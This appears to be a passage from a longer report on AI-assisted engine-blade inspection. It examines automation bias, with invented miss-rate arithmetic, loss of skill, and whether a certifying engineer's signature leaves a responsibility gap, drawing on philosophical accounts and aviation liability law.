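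On average, advice from software can still make people more accurate. Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, reviews a test in which 15 physicians assessed 900 breast lesions on ultrasound with and without an AI program. With the program, their average score rose from 0.83 to 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of harmful from harmless lesions. They also agreed with each other more. Elnaeem calls the gain modest and notes that the physicians worked without the live examination or the patient's history. The review still lists automation bias among the main risks of relying uncritically on AI output. People can gain from following advice that is usually right and still do badly whenever it is wrong.

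### The missed-crack case in numbers

This example uses invented rates to show how a tool's errors combine with an engineer's. Suppose that one blade in 1,000 has a crack, and that the tool finds 95% of cracked blades and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones. Suppose also that the certifying engineer reviews the images personally and would find 90% of cracked blades without the tool.

Of 100,000 blades, 100 have a crack and 99,900 are sound. The tool flags 95 of the cracked blades and misses the other five. It also flags 1,998 sound blades, so only about 4.5% of its 2,093 flags are on cracked blades.

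If the engineer searches every blade as carefully as they would alone, and their misses are independent of the tool's, they find 90% of those five cracks and miss half a crack on average. If they skim because the tool has flagged nothing, they might find only 20%, which is one crack. The table assumes that the engineer never dismisses a correct flag.

| Who looks for the cracks | Missed, out of 100 cracks |
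| --- | --- |
| Engineer alone | 10 |
| Tool alone | 5 |
| Tool, and an engineer who finds 20% of what it missed | 4 |
| Tool, and an engineer who finds 42%, like the BAM trainees | 2.9 |
| Tool and engineer, fully independent | 0.5 |

The skimming engineer and the tool together miss 4% of cracks, compared with the 10% the engineer would miss alone. So an airline that wanted only to miss fewer cracks would be right to use the tool, despite automation bias. But nearly all the protection comes from the tool. The engineer corrects one in five of the tool's misses, which matters when judging how much control the signer had.

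The result also depends on how good the tool is. If the engineer still finds only 20% of what the tool missed, the pair beats the engineer alone only when the tool finds more than 87.5% of the cracks. Tse's compressor system fell just short of that threshold. The comparison is loose because Tse counted defective stages rather than cracks, but it shows that a tool can't be assumed to meet the threshold.

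False alarms can also cancel the tool's advantage. The engineer sees about 21 of them for every real crack that the tool flags. If so many false alarms from soot and glare lead the engineer to dismiss six of the 95 correct flags, the engineer and the tool together miss ten cracks in 100, the same as the engineer alone.

The 0.5% figure is probably too optimistic for any real pairing of engineer and software, even if the engineer is conscientious. Faint or badly lit cracks are hard for both to detect, so the two will tend to miss the same ones.

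Experience does little to correct the engineer's habits, because the tool passes a cracked blade only once in 20,000 blades, or once in 250 inspections of an 80-blade stage. An engineer who did two such inspections a week would encounter a miss about every two and a half years and, at a catch rate of 20%, would notice one about every twelve years. In the same 250 inspections, the engineer would see about 400 false alarms and 19 cracks that the tool had found correctly. The engineer would reasonably conclude that the tool raises many false alarms but never misses a crack.

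Each decision to skim also looks sensible on its own. A blade has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being cracked before the tool runs, and about a 1 in 20,000 chance once the tool has passed it. An engineer with an aircraft waiting would need a strong reason to spend as long as before inspecting a blade the tool has passed.

### Adding a second person

A maintenance organisation might respond by having a second engineer check the first, but this works only if the second engineer looks carefully. If the second engineer also finds just 20% of what the tool and the first engineer missed, the misses fall from 4% to 3.2%.

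Psychologists expect people to put in somewhat less effort when they share a task, because each may assume the other will catch any mistake. They call this social loafing. Bertović looked for it in two experiments with ultrasonic images and did not find it.

In the first experiment, 29 people, mostly trainees, did the same inspection twice, once believing they were working alone and once believing a partner would inspect the same images afterwards. They did equally well both times. In the second, 55 people checked a report that contained 13 mistakes and had supposedly been written by another inspector. Some participants read that the inspector had long experience, but this made no difference. The checkers' results had fewer missed defects and fewer false alarms than the report.

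These null results offer limited reassurance because the supposed inspector had made mistakes in about a third of the task, so the checkers could soon see that they had to make up for a poor colleague. They would not get that warning from a tool that misses one crack in 20. In a 2013 study by Manzey, Boehme and Schöbel, people monitoring an automatic system did check it less when they thought they had a partner, and they ran a higher risk of missing a failure. The effect shrank when they expected feedback on their own performance. In an earlier flight simulation, crews of two were no better than individuals at noticing what the automation had missed.

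Analysts at the Palisades nuclear plant missed the same crack in eight real inspections over 11 years, although the ultrasonic recordings contained its signal each time, which is a clearer warning. The crack was in a tube through the lid of the reactor vessel, and the plant found the resulting leak in November 2018. *Human Factors in Nondestructive Examination* (Sanquist, Morrow and colleagues, 2022), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the case.

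Analysts had mistaken the signal for a harmless effect of the tube's shape, and later analysts accepted that reading. Their training had concentrated on cracks at the outer surface, but this crack was on the inside. They also compared each recording only with the one before it, which hid how much the crack had grown. Nobody carried out an independent review.

Seven more inspections at Palisades did little good because the later analysts started from the earlier reading, "harmless geometry". No AI was involved, but an engineer who starts from a tool's finding of "no blade outside limits" is in much the same position.

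The equipment was not at fault, since according to Sanquist and colleagues the procedures were qualified to reveal such flaws and the signals were in the data. The same was true at the Shearon Harris plant, where analysts missed a flaw in 2012 that a review of the data found the next year. This matters for the AI tools that the nuclear industry is now testing. Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) report that machine-learning systems are close to passing the performance tests for ultrasonic inspection of reactor-lid tubes. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is evaluating commercial systems for the NRC as aids to a human analyst. A pass would show what the software can find under test conditions, but not how well a tired analyst corrects its mistakes.

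### Loss of skill

The arithmetic above used a fixed rate of 90% for the cracks the engineer would find unaided. That rate depends on practice, and the engineer gets much less practice when a tool does most of the searching.

Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, argue that AI could erode experts' skill without their noticing. Their best evidence is a study by Casner and colleagues of pilots who had learned to fly by hand and then spent most of their careers with a high level of automation. The pilots were rusty at handling the controls and scanning the instruments, but these skills were largely intact. Their thinking had suffered much more. They lost track of where the aircraft was and what came next, and had trouble recognising failed instruments.

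Reading a borescope video is closer to those thinking tasks than to handling the controls. Applying the autopilot findings to inspection tools is still a guess, since Macnamara and colleagues knew of no research in 2024 on how AI assistants affect their users' skill. Much will also depend on the tool's design. An inspector still gets some practice from watching the whole video with boxes drawn on it, but very little from seeing only a list of flagged blades.

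If the engineer's unaided detection rate fell from 90% to 70%, the drop would be hard to notice while the tool was working. Even if the engineer's and the tool's checks were fully independent, the share of cracks that both missed would rise only from 0.5% to 1.5%. But when the tool was unavailable, the engineer would miss 30% of cracks instead of 10%.

Trainees may never reach 90% in the first place. Someone who learns with the tool can perform well from the start, and they and their supervisor may not realise how much of that performance depends on the software. The nuclear industry already faces a possible shortage of certified analysts, according to Elen and colleagues. A shortage makes AI tools more attractive and leaves fewer experienced people to teach beginners to read the data without the tools.

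### What makes people check more

The simplest remedy is to warn people that the tool makes mistakes, but the evidence that this works is mixed. Bertović told half the trainees that the program was "almost always correct" and the other half that it was "not always correct", and found no difference in how the two groups rated it. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, found a benefit in an experiment where participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI system's recommendations. Participants who had read about possible system errors checked the information more thoroughly than the others, and those who checked more thoroughly tended to make better choices.

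Bertović cites a flight simulation study, published by Skitka and colleagues in 2000, as evidence that telling people about errors is not enough. Kupfer and colleagues, however, report that participants in the same study did better if they had learned about automation bias and been encouraged to verify. Perhaps it helps more to explain how people go wrong with a tool than to say that the tool is imperfect. Either way, a line in the user manual about possible errors seems to be weak protection.

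There is better evidence for letting people experience the tool's failures. In several experiments with simulated process control, people who had seen the system fail during training checked it more afterwards. A maintenance organisation could do this by giving engineers videos of cracked blades that the tool had passed. Engineers won't learn this from ordinary work, where the tool passes a cracked blade only once in every 20,000 blades.

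Reminding people that they are responsible seems to do less. In the hiring experiment, participants who read that the decision was their responsibility did not check more than the others, which surprised Kupfer and colleagues. In earlier flight simulations, accountability reduced automation bias in students, but Mosier and colleagues did not find the same effect in professional pilots. They suggested that pilots already feel strongly accountable, so a reminder adds nothing. Certifying engineers are probably similar. The law can require a person to oversee the tool, and the signature identifies that person, but neither should be expected to make the engineer inspect blade 70 more carefully.

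Hiding the tool's answer until the engineer has looked is a more direct solution. Bertović recommends that a second inspector should not know the first one's results, and the same reasoning applies when the first inspector is software. In nuclear inspection, PNNL recommends that independent reviewers read the data twice. Sanquist and colleagues also suggest comparing new data with earlier inspections as well as the latest one, a comparison that might have exposed the crack at Palisades. These steps take time, and an organisation that bought the tool to save time will be tempted to let the second reader start from the first reader's result.

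Better working conditions help people find defects whether or not they use a tool. McGrath, Holstein and Bertović (2016), in *How NDT Companies Can Benefit From Human Factors Knowledge*, describe tests in which inspectors' detection rates changed from day to day, and even between morning and afternoon. They also report that the two analysts at Shearon Harris had worked 24 and 17 days without a day off. However, two later studies did not confirm that time pressure and other stress make inspectors worse. In one, inspectors under pressure seem to have coped by concentrating on the most important information.

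The advice on breaks conflicts. McGrath and colleagues cite research on radar operators and mammogram readers that supports a break after 30 minutes. Sanquist and colleagues recommend reading a complete set of ultrasonic data without interruption, which can take 90 minutes. The two can be reconciled if the engineer chooses when to pause and nobody else interrupts. Software that spares people the dullest part of the search could also leave them more attentive for the rest, provided that somebody still looks at the blades it has passed. EPRI Journal (2025), the magazine of an American electric power research institute, argues that the volume of data makes reactor-lid inspections a good candidate for AI.

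An organisation that can't have every engine read in full twice might have its engineers read one stage in ten before they see the tool's result. With the rates used above, this would reduce missed cracks only from 4% to about 3.7%. It would also be a slow way to measure the tool, because the sample would include one of the tool's misses only once in 200,000 blades. It would mainly keep engineers in practice. To find out how often engineers catch the tool's mistakes, the organisation would have to slip known cracks into the videos and count how many the engineers report.

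## Whether a signature without control leaves a responsibility gap

An engineer who would catch only a few of the tool's misses still signs for the whole inspection. If a blade then breaks, people will look for someone to blame and find the engineer's signature. But the engineer may not deserve that blame, and possibly nobody else does either. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a harm seems to warrant blame but nobody meets the conditions for it. Whether anyone deserves blame is a moral question. Liability, which covers what a court or a licensing authority could do to the engineer, follows different rules.

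### Control and knowledge

Most accounts of blame set two conditions. The first is that the person had control, meaning they could decide freely and had real alternatives. A mechanic who sees the wrong bolt but has no power to stop the flight lacks this control. The second is that the person knew the relevant facts or should have known them, a condition that isn't met when a mechanic fits the wrong bolt because the supplier mislabelled the box.

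In the missed-crack case, the engineer didn't know about the crack. That excuses them only if they couldn't reasonably have found out, so it matters whether a careful person would have seen it in the video. Control is harder to judge, because the engineer had almost no control over the tool's search but could, at least on paper, have refused to sign.

### Matthias's argument

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), the best-known argument for a gap, starts from the ordinary rule for machines. An operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the result, because the operator knows from the manual what to expect. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, we hold the person who lit a candle responsible if it burns down a house, but we hold the manufacturer responsible if the candle explodes. Sometimes neither has control, as when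 a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. People then accept that nobody is responsible and share the cost.

Matthias thinks that learning machines will make such cases common. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they knew enough about its behaviour and had enough control over it.
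2. A programmer who trains a neural network cannot read off what it has learned or failed to learn, and can only test it.
3. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory and makes errors as it learns, so its maker cannot predict what it will do.
4. The operator often cannot supervise the machine, because it has information the operator lacks, works too fast, or would cost too much to watch.
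5. Society cannot do without such machines.
6. So there will be more and more harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

One of his examples is a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody could have predicted what it would do that day.

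### How much of it applies to an inspection tool

If the tool in the missed-crack case doesn't learn in use, its software stays the same until the producer issues an update. The producer can then test the exact version that hangars will run, and test again before each update, so it can't give the lift manufacturer's excuse.

The network is still opaque. Tse's experiment with the on-screen text showed that a test can expose a wrong cue, but only if somebody thinks to run it. Matthias also rejects statistics as an answer, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a particular lift won't make an error. This seems too strict for maintenance. No inspector can guarantee a particular blade either, yet we would blame an organisation that knowingly used a method that missed 40% of cracks. If people know that a tool misses one crack in 20, they can decide whether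 to rely on it without knowing which cracks it will miss.

An engineer can easily reject a false alarm, but checking whether the tool missed a defect means searching the blades again. The engineer could do this using the video the inspector saved, but doesn't have the time. Matthias also recognizes this kind of limit when he says that supervision may be impossible for economic reasons.

He considered something like the engineer's sign-off only in a footnote, about a program that looks for cancer cells. He calls it "the trivial solution" to have a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility. He dismisses it because the program is meant for places without an experienced pathologist, and adds that nobody would need the machine if an expert were always available. Although his objection seems not to apply to aviation, where the law requires an expert, checking everything would cancel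 the time the AI saves. The organisation therefore has a reason to keep the expert's signature and drop most of the checking.

The claim that society can't do without the machine is the weakest when applied to borescope inspection. Workshops inspected blades without AI before and could do so again, at a higher cost. If a responsibility gap opens, it is because someone chose to use the tool in a certain way, and that person may have had plenty of knowledge and control.

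Matthias's ordinary rule also gives an awkward answer here. If a producer sells a tool as finding 95% of cracks, the tool is working to specification when it misses the other 5%, so the rule makes the operator responsible for the miss. The operator is presumably the inspector who ran the tool, or the maintenance organisation, while the engineer who signed the release may never have used the tool.

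### Blame on the wrong person

Matthias worries about cases where nobody deserves the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes cases where people blame someone anyway, and choose the wrong person. A car's crumple zone folds in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming the nearest operator in this way protects the system at the operator's expense.

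One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. It began during maintenance, when two workers trying to fix a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open. Backup water couldn't get through because a maintenance worker had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed its position. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and concluded there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps.

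Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Yet the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and the workers had tested the valves under instructions that cut corners to save time and money.

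Elish accepts that the workers' actions led to the accident and made it worse, but she objects to accounts that stop there. A newspaper headline that read "Engineer signed off cracked blade" would likewise be accurate, but it would leave out the score threshold, the bought-in software and the ten minutes that the schedule allowed for verification.

The person nearest to an automatic system can be blamed whether or not they override it. The operators at Three Mile Island took the blame for overriding one, while the certifying engineer would take it for failing to do so.

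Elish picked a few famous accidents to illustrate her concept, including the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, so her evidence shows that blame can fall on someone who had little control, but not how often this happens. Her concept is compatible with Matthias's responsibility gap, because when nobody clearly deserves blame, the public may still blame whoever is easiest to name. The remedies differ, though. Closing a gap requires giving someone more control than anyone now has. If the engineer is a crumple zone, other people already have that control, and an investigation should trace the decisions back to them.

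### Four gaps, and what a signature does to each

A responsibility gap can arise even with a tool that never learns. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) gives the example of a bureaucracy, where so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody controls enough of it to deserve blame. This "problem of many hands" is much older than machine learning. The missed-crack case also involves many people, from those who labelled the training images to the engineer who signed.

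They also argue that "responsibility gap" covers four separate problems, and a signature affects each differently.

| Gap | What is missing | What the engineer's signature does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | Names a candidate, but gives that person no knowledge or control |
| Moral accountability | People able to explain their decisions to others | Names someone who must explain, though they may not be able to |
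| Public accountability | Public bodies that explain their conduct to the public | Very little, because the engineer doesn't speak for the aviation authority |
| Active responsibility | People who see their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Makes the engineer's duty clear, but gives no extra time or skill |

The signature helps most with moral accountability, because the passengers' families and the airline at least know whom to ask. But the engineer needs information about the tool to give them a good answer, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that technology companies usually avoid sharing their data and engineering insights, partly from fear of industrial espionage. An engineer who doesn't know the tool's threshold can't explain why the crack fell below it. They may still be able to explain why they relied on the tool, if they knew how often it missed cracks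 and under what conditions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that people can sometimes answer for using an opaque system, provided that they understand its limits.

Active responsibility is the duty to prevent future harm. Signing makes the engineer feel this duty more strongly, although the evidence on reminders suggests that feeling responsible doesn't make people check more. It has no such effect on the producer's staff. A programmer could even reason that one more missed hairline crack in the training images hardly matters, because a licensed person will check everything anyway.

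To avoid these gaps, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want at least one person in the chain to know what the system can and cannot do, and to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it. The missed-crack case might have no such person. The producer's staff might know the tool's weaknesses but think of the inspection as the customer's business, while the certifying engineer expects to answer for the inspection but has never heard of those weaknesses. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear a similar split with automated cars, where only the designers have the skill to prevent accidents and only the drivers have the motivation.

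### The engineer agreed to sign

One reply is that nobody forced the engineer to sign. Certifying engineers train for years, know that their names go on the record, and may refuse to sign. On this view, we should blame them for the signature, which they controlled, even though they had little control over the crack.

This works well if the engineer knew what they were relying on. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a sufficiently trained military commander who deploys a weapon system knowing that it is unpredictable. If it unlawfully kills civilians, we can reasonably blame the commander for deploying it. An engineer who knew that the tool often missed cracks at the blade root, and that nobody had watched the video, would be in a similar position.

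The reply is much weaker if the engineer didn't know that the role's risks had changed. Perhaps the organisation introduced the tool with a short bulletin that didn't mention the change, and the work card said only "no blade outside limits". The engineer agreed to answer questions about their verification when they accepted the role, but it doesn't follow that they deserve blame for everything it failed to reveal.

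### Blame can be shared

If the engineer skipped a required check and the producer concealed a weakness, neither fault makes the other smaller, though people sometimes talk as if there were a fixed amount of blame to divide between them. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) defends this view for medicine, arguing that "responsibility can be distributed without becoming dissolved". It rejects the practice of placing a human signature at the end of an algorithmic process and treating the matter as settled.

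Their paper is a conceptual argument with no new data, but it includes a useful test of what anyone could reasonably demand of a professional. Borrowed for the missed-crack case, it becomes four questions:

- Did the professional standard require the engineer to look at the video, or only to confirm that the inspector had finished?
- Could anyone reasonably demand that of this engineer, with the training, time and information they had?
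- Did the engineer do less than that?
- Would doing it have revealed the crack?

An engineer's responsibility could differ between two hangars that use the same software. In one, engineers have learned what the tool tends to miss and can delay a release to check. In the other, they can use the tool but don't know what it tends to miss, and the queue of aircraft leaves them no time to check. Tambone and colleagues would expect more of the engineer in the first hangar, but they warn that poor working conditions don't automatically cancel a professional's duties. The engineer in the second hangar might still have a duty to say that the procedure was unworkable.

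### The people who chose the tool

Whoever decided to use the tool often meets the conditions for blame better than the person who signed. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The legal process focused on the driver, who could have intervened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Uber and the state's authorities also deserve some blame, at least on the face of it. Uber had chosen to test features on a public road before they were safe, and the authorities had allowed it in the hope of attracting technology companies.

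In the missed-crack case, the counterpart is the manager who bought the tool and allowed a clear result to stand without anyone watching the video. The manager had weeks to decide, while the engineer had perhaps ten minutes with an aircraft waiting. The manager could have asked the producer how often the tool missed defects, and kept the old procedure until a good answer came.

The manager may have an excuse as well. If they asked for the miss rate and received a false figure, most of the blame moves to the producer. If they saw only a claim of faster inspections and better accuracy, and asked no questions, the excuse is weak. The engineer and the manager can both be at fault, so evidence against the manager doesn't by itself clear the engineer.

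### Harms without a culprit

Some accidents may be nobody's fault, and perhaps that is acceptable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a 2016 version of this reply by Simpson and Müller, who compare AI with bridges. A bridge can collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and people accept that nobody is to blame. On this view, the same can hold for AI if it reduces the total risk, keeps the risk to each person as small as possible, and fails as rarely as the technology allows.

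In the invented figures used earlier, a skimming engineer with the tool missed four cracks in 100, fewer than an engineer alone. It still matters who is to blame for those four, because an independent reading of the video could have caught most of them. A much lower failure rate was feasible, and the organisation declined to pay for it. That may have been a reasonable decision, since nobody can spend without limit on one inspection, but Simpson and Müller's standard, taken literally, would not excuse it.

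Santoni de Sio and Mecacci similarly object that if the experts who build and run a technology also decide how safe is safe enough, they may honestly conclude that nobody is ever at fault. They point out that courts in medical cases have moved away from relying only on the profession's own opinion of reasonable care. A maintenance organisation that sets its own acceptable miss rate would likewise be judging its own conduct.

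### Why engineers want a human to answer

Many engineers think that accountability should stay with a human professional, however good the tools become. Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, written after a round table at a Brazilian engineering congress. Most of them are academics, and one is from the software company Dassault Systèmes. They argue that AI cannot be a moral or legal agent, so a human must answer for what it does. AI can also produce a wrong result that looks professional, and it lacks the understanding to notice the mistake, which in mechanical engineering can injure people. An engineer who hands over the judgement, even tacitly, gives up the care that the public expects from the profession.

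Another reason is practical. An investigator can question an engineer, and an authority can retrain the engineer or withdraw their authorisation. Neither can do anything comparable to software, which has no career that a sanction could affect.

These are good reasons to reject the excuse that "the AI did it". But they show only that some human should be accountable, and that could be the producer's programmers or the organisation's managers. Cunha and colleagues themselves say that when AI takes part in multi-step work, accountability includes oversight of the objectives, assumptions, intermediate decisions and validation. A certifying engineer oversees almost none of that for an inspection tool. If accountability should follow oversight, much of it belongs to engineers at the producer and to whoever approved the tool at the maintenance organisation.

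Cunha and colleagues also admit that AI creates "a clear responsibility gap if not properly governed". They ask for organisational rules, validation and records of AI-assisted work, as well as careful engineers. A company that quoted only their line about the engineer's ultimate responsibility would leave out these organisational safeguards.

### How people feel when they have no choice

An overseer might also stop feeling responsible once the machine has made most of the decision. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 274 people who had no particular expertise. Each participant watched ten videos from a simulated delivery drone. When the drone got into trouble, they had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out the unsafe actions and left six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group.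 In the last video, every action led to a crash, so that all participants had a failure to think about.

Those with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two or more. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to the crash. There was no significant difference between the groups with two, four and six actions. The paper is inconsistent about the AI's responsibility. The abstract reports that judgements of it didn't change between groups, but the results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions. Judgements of the developer's responsibility didn't differ significantly.

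People with a single option also made the best decisions in the first nine videos, because the AI had left them only the right one. Faas and colleagues want designers to notice that removing choices can make a system safer while the overseer feels less responsible. They warn against trying to restore that sense of responsibility with choices that make no difference. Participants could always reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting everything solved nothing.

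A certifying engineer may likewise be able to watch the whole video only in theory, if the schedule leaves no time for it. The parallel is loose because the participants were amateurs who risked nothing, and they chose between actions rather than searching for something the AI had missed. The experiment also measured how responsible people felt, not whether they deserved blame. An engineer could deserve blame without feeling responsible, or feel terrible about a crack that nobody could have seen.

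### A judgement that nobody owns

*When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) is a short workshop position paper that draws its cases from academic peer review and journalism and reports no experiment. It examines judgements that are shaped by AI and that no person or institution is prepared to stand behind. In Ye's account, a reviewer who uses AI to polish their own criticism of a paper owns that criticism. A reviewer who submits objections written by a model, and couldn't defend them if the paper's authors replied, is formally responsible for a judgement that nobody owns.

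The difference applies to inspection. Suppose the cracked blade was number 43. The inspector copied a result for all 80 blades. The engineer verified that the inspector had completed the task. The producer supplied software with a certain average success rate and never promised anything about blade 43. Each could truthfully say that they hadn't judged the blade to be sound, even though the records contain every required signature.

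Ye proposes identifying the judgements for which someone must be able to say that they understand the judgement, endorse it and take responsibility for its consequences. A log showing that AI took part isn't enough, because it can't show whether anyone adopted the result as their own. A maintenance organisation would find it hard to choose which judgements need an owner. Requiring one for the judgement on each blade would bring back the full inspection that the tool was meant to shorten. Requiring one only for the decision to trust the tool would take much less work, but nobody would own the judgement on blade 43.

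### Three versions of the missed-crack case

How far these positions disagree depends on facts that the case has so far left open.

In one version, the manual required a trained person to view every blade, and the engineer signed knowing that nobody had. The engineer had both knowledge and control, so even Matthias would find no responsibility gap. Elish would ask whether managers had made such signatures routine. If they had, they would be responsible as well as the engineer.

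In another case, the producer had found in its own tests that the tool was poor at detecting cracks near the blade root, but left this out of the user manual. The engineer followed an approved procedure and had no way of knowing about the weakness. Most of the blame then belongs to the producer. Matthias also allows for this, saying that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a machine without proper warning of its dangers. The engineering view is compatible with this verdict if it means that the certifying engineer must still explain the release, but it turns the engineer into a crumple zone if it means that they deserve the blame.

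The real disagreement is about a version of the case in which everyone seems to have behaved well. The producer tested the tool and published a miss rate of 5%, the organisation approved a procedure that allowed for it, and the engineer checked a sample of the video as the procedure required. The crack was among the 5% that the tool misses. Simpson and Müller could say that there is no culprit if a lower miss rate wasn't feasible. Cunha and colleagues would still hold a human engineer accountable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would ask who decided that 5% was acceptable, and whether that person could defend the figure to people outside the profession.

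It seems right to ask first whether a named person compared the tool with a full human reading of the video and can explain why the extra safety of a full reading wasn't worth the cost. If so, the accident may have no culprit, but the passengers' families can at least hear the reasons and dispute them. If nobody made that comparison, the fault lies mainly with the people who put the tool into service.

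## What the engineer and the employer can be held liable for

The consequences for an engineer depend on who brings the case and what they have to prove, so they may not match how much blame the engineer deserves. Even an engineer who deserves little blame can lose a licence or face a criminal charge, and a seriously blameworthy one may never pay compensation. If the broken blade in the missed-crack case had injured passengers, the airline would normally pay them, and the maintenance organisation would be liable for any negligence by its engineer. But the engineer could not pass a prison sentence or licence suspension on to an employer or insurer.

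### Four kinds of exposure

| Exposure | Who starts it | Who bears it | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licence action | The aviation authority | The engineer, or the maintenance organisation if its own approval is at stake | Whether they broke the maintenance rules |
| Criminal prosecution | A public prosecutor | The engineer, managers and, in some countries, the company | Whether their conduct was a crime, such as manslaughter by negligence |
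| Negligence claim | Whoever suffered the loss, or their insurer | Usually the employer and its insurer | Whether a lack of reasonable care caused the loss |
| Dismissal or discipline | The employer | The engineer | The employment contract, company policy and local employment law |

Under the European licensing rules, an authority can suspend, limit or revoke an engineer's licence for negligent maintenance, or for signing a release without verifying that the work had been done, even if no accident follows. An engineer who signed without asking any questions could therefore face licence action even if the blade had held. An engineer who verified the work as the procedure required has a good defence, even though the tool missed a crack.

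A European engineer also needs an authorisation from the maintenance organisation, which can withdraw it without waiting for the authority or a court. Just-culture rules should protect an engineer who makes an honest mistake, but the employer is usually the first to judge whether the mistake was honest. In the missed-crack case, the employer would be judging the engineer's reliance on a tool it had bought.

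### Why passengers usually claim from the airline

The Montreal Convention, a 1999 treaty, governs injury claims on most international flights. Passengers don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. The airline owes each injured passenger their proven losses up to 151,880 special drawing rights (SDR), a unit defined by the International Monetary Fund. *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024), from the United Nations aviation agency ICAO, puts this limit at about US$202,500.

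Liability above that amount has no fixed ceiling, according to IATA (2024), the airlines' trade association. The airline can contest the excess by showing that it wasn't negligent, according to the law firm Deneys' summary, *Soaring limits airline liability under Montreal Convention 1999*. A passenger with losses of 500,000 SDR would receive the first 151,880 regardless, and the other 348,120 unless the airline proved its defence. Under Article 21 of the treaty, the airline must show either that it, its employees and its agents weren't negligent, or that a third party was solely to blame. Hiring an outside workshop to inspect the engine may therefore not help the airline.

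It makes no difference to the passenger whether a person or a program missed the crack. The aviation lawyer Phippard makes this point about AI in general in *It's the robot's fault! Artificial intelligence in the aerospace sector*, and adds that insurers try to settle such claims as quickly as possible. A passenger could also try to sue the engineer, but would have to prove negligence, and the engineer probably has far less money than the airline.

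### When the employer pays

An employer is normally liable for harm its employees negligently cause in the course of their work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. In English law, the employer can in principle reclaim any damages it pays from the employee, and the House of Lords allowed such a claim against a lorry driver in 1957. Insurers rarely pursue these claims, so an employed engineer seldom has to pay damages for an ordinary mistake.

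An employer's vicarious liability covers the engineer's negligence but not the tool's errors. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues on how English law would deal with harm from AI. *You could be liable for not using AI*, by the barrister Mandagere (2026), summarises their view that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because it isn't a legal person. The statement isn't binding, but the law firm Mills & Reeve expects it to influence judges.

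If the inspector and the engineer both took reasonable care and only the tool failed, the maintenance organisation cannot be held liable for an employee's negligence. A claimant would have to show that the organisation broke a contract or was itself negligent, perhaps by buying the tool without testing it or by giving the engineer only ten minutes for verification.

English law imposes stricter duties in some relationships. In the UKJT's medical example, a hospital trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool could be liable for the tool's fault even if the trust took every reasonable step, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, another law firm's summary. The trust owes its patients a duty that it can't hand to a supplier. A court would have to decide whether a maintenance organisation owes passengers a similar duty. Their relationship is less direct, since passengers don't choose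 the workshop and probably don't know its name.

### Passing the claim along

The airline, or its insurer, can try to recover what it has paid. Article 37 of the Montreal Convention does not affect any right it has to claim from third parties. In the missed-crack case, the airline would probably start with the maintenance organisation, which had contracted to do the inspection. The organisation could then claim from the producer. The UKJT expects contracts to settle most disputes of this kind. Where several parties are liable for the same damage, English courts can divide the cost between them under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

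Each claim along the chain needs its own legal basis, so someone in the middle can end up paying compensation they cannot recover from anyone else. Phippard warns that it may be difficult to show that an AI system was at fault, because an unexpected result isn't necessarily a wrong one. The producer can reply that it never claimed the tool would find every crack, but the maintenance organisation may have promised the airline a proper inspection with no allowance for missed cracks.

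### The Concorde mechanic

Criminal cases are less predictable, and the engineer can be charged personally. On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde crashed after take-off from Paris, and 113 people died. According to the prosecution, the aircraft had run over a titanium strip from a Continental Airlines DC-10. The strip burst a tyre, and pieces of rubber punctured a fuel tank. A Continental mechanic had fitted the strip in Houston 16 days earlier to replace a worn engine part. *Concorde Crash* (2011), an account of the trial by the law firm HFW, reports the prosecution's complaint that the strip was badly secured and shouldn't have been titanium.

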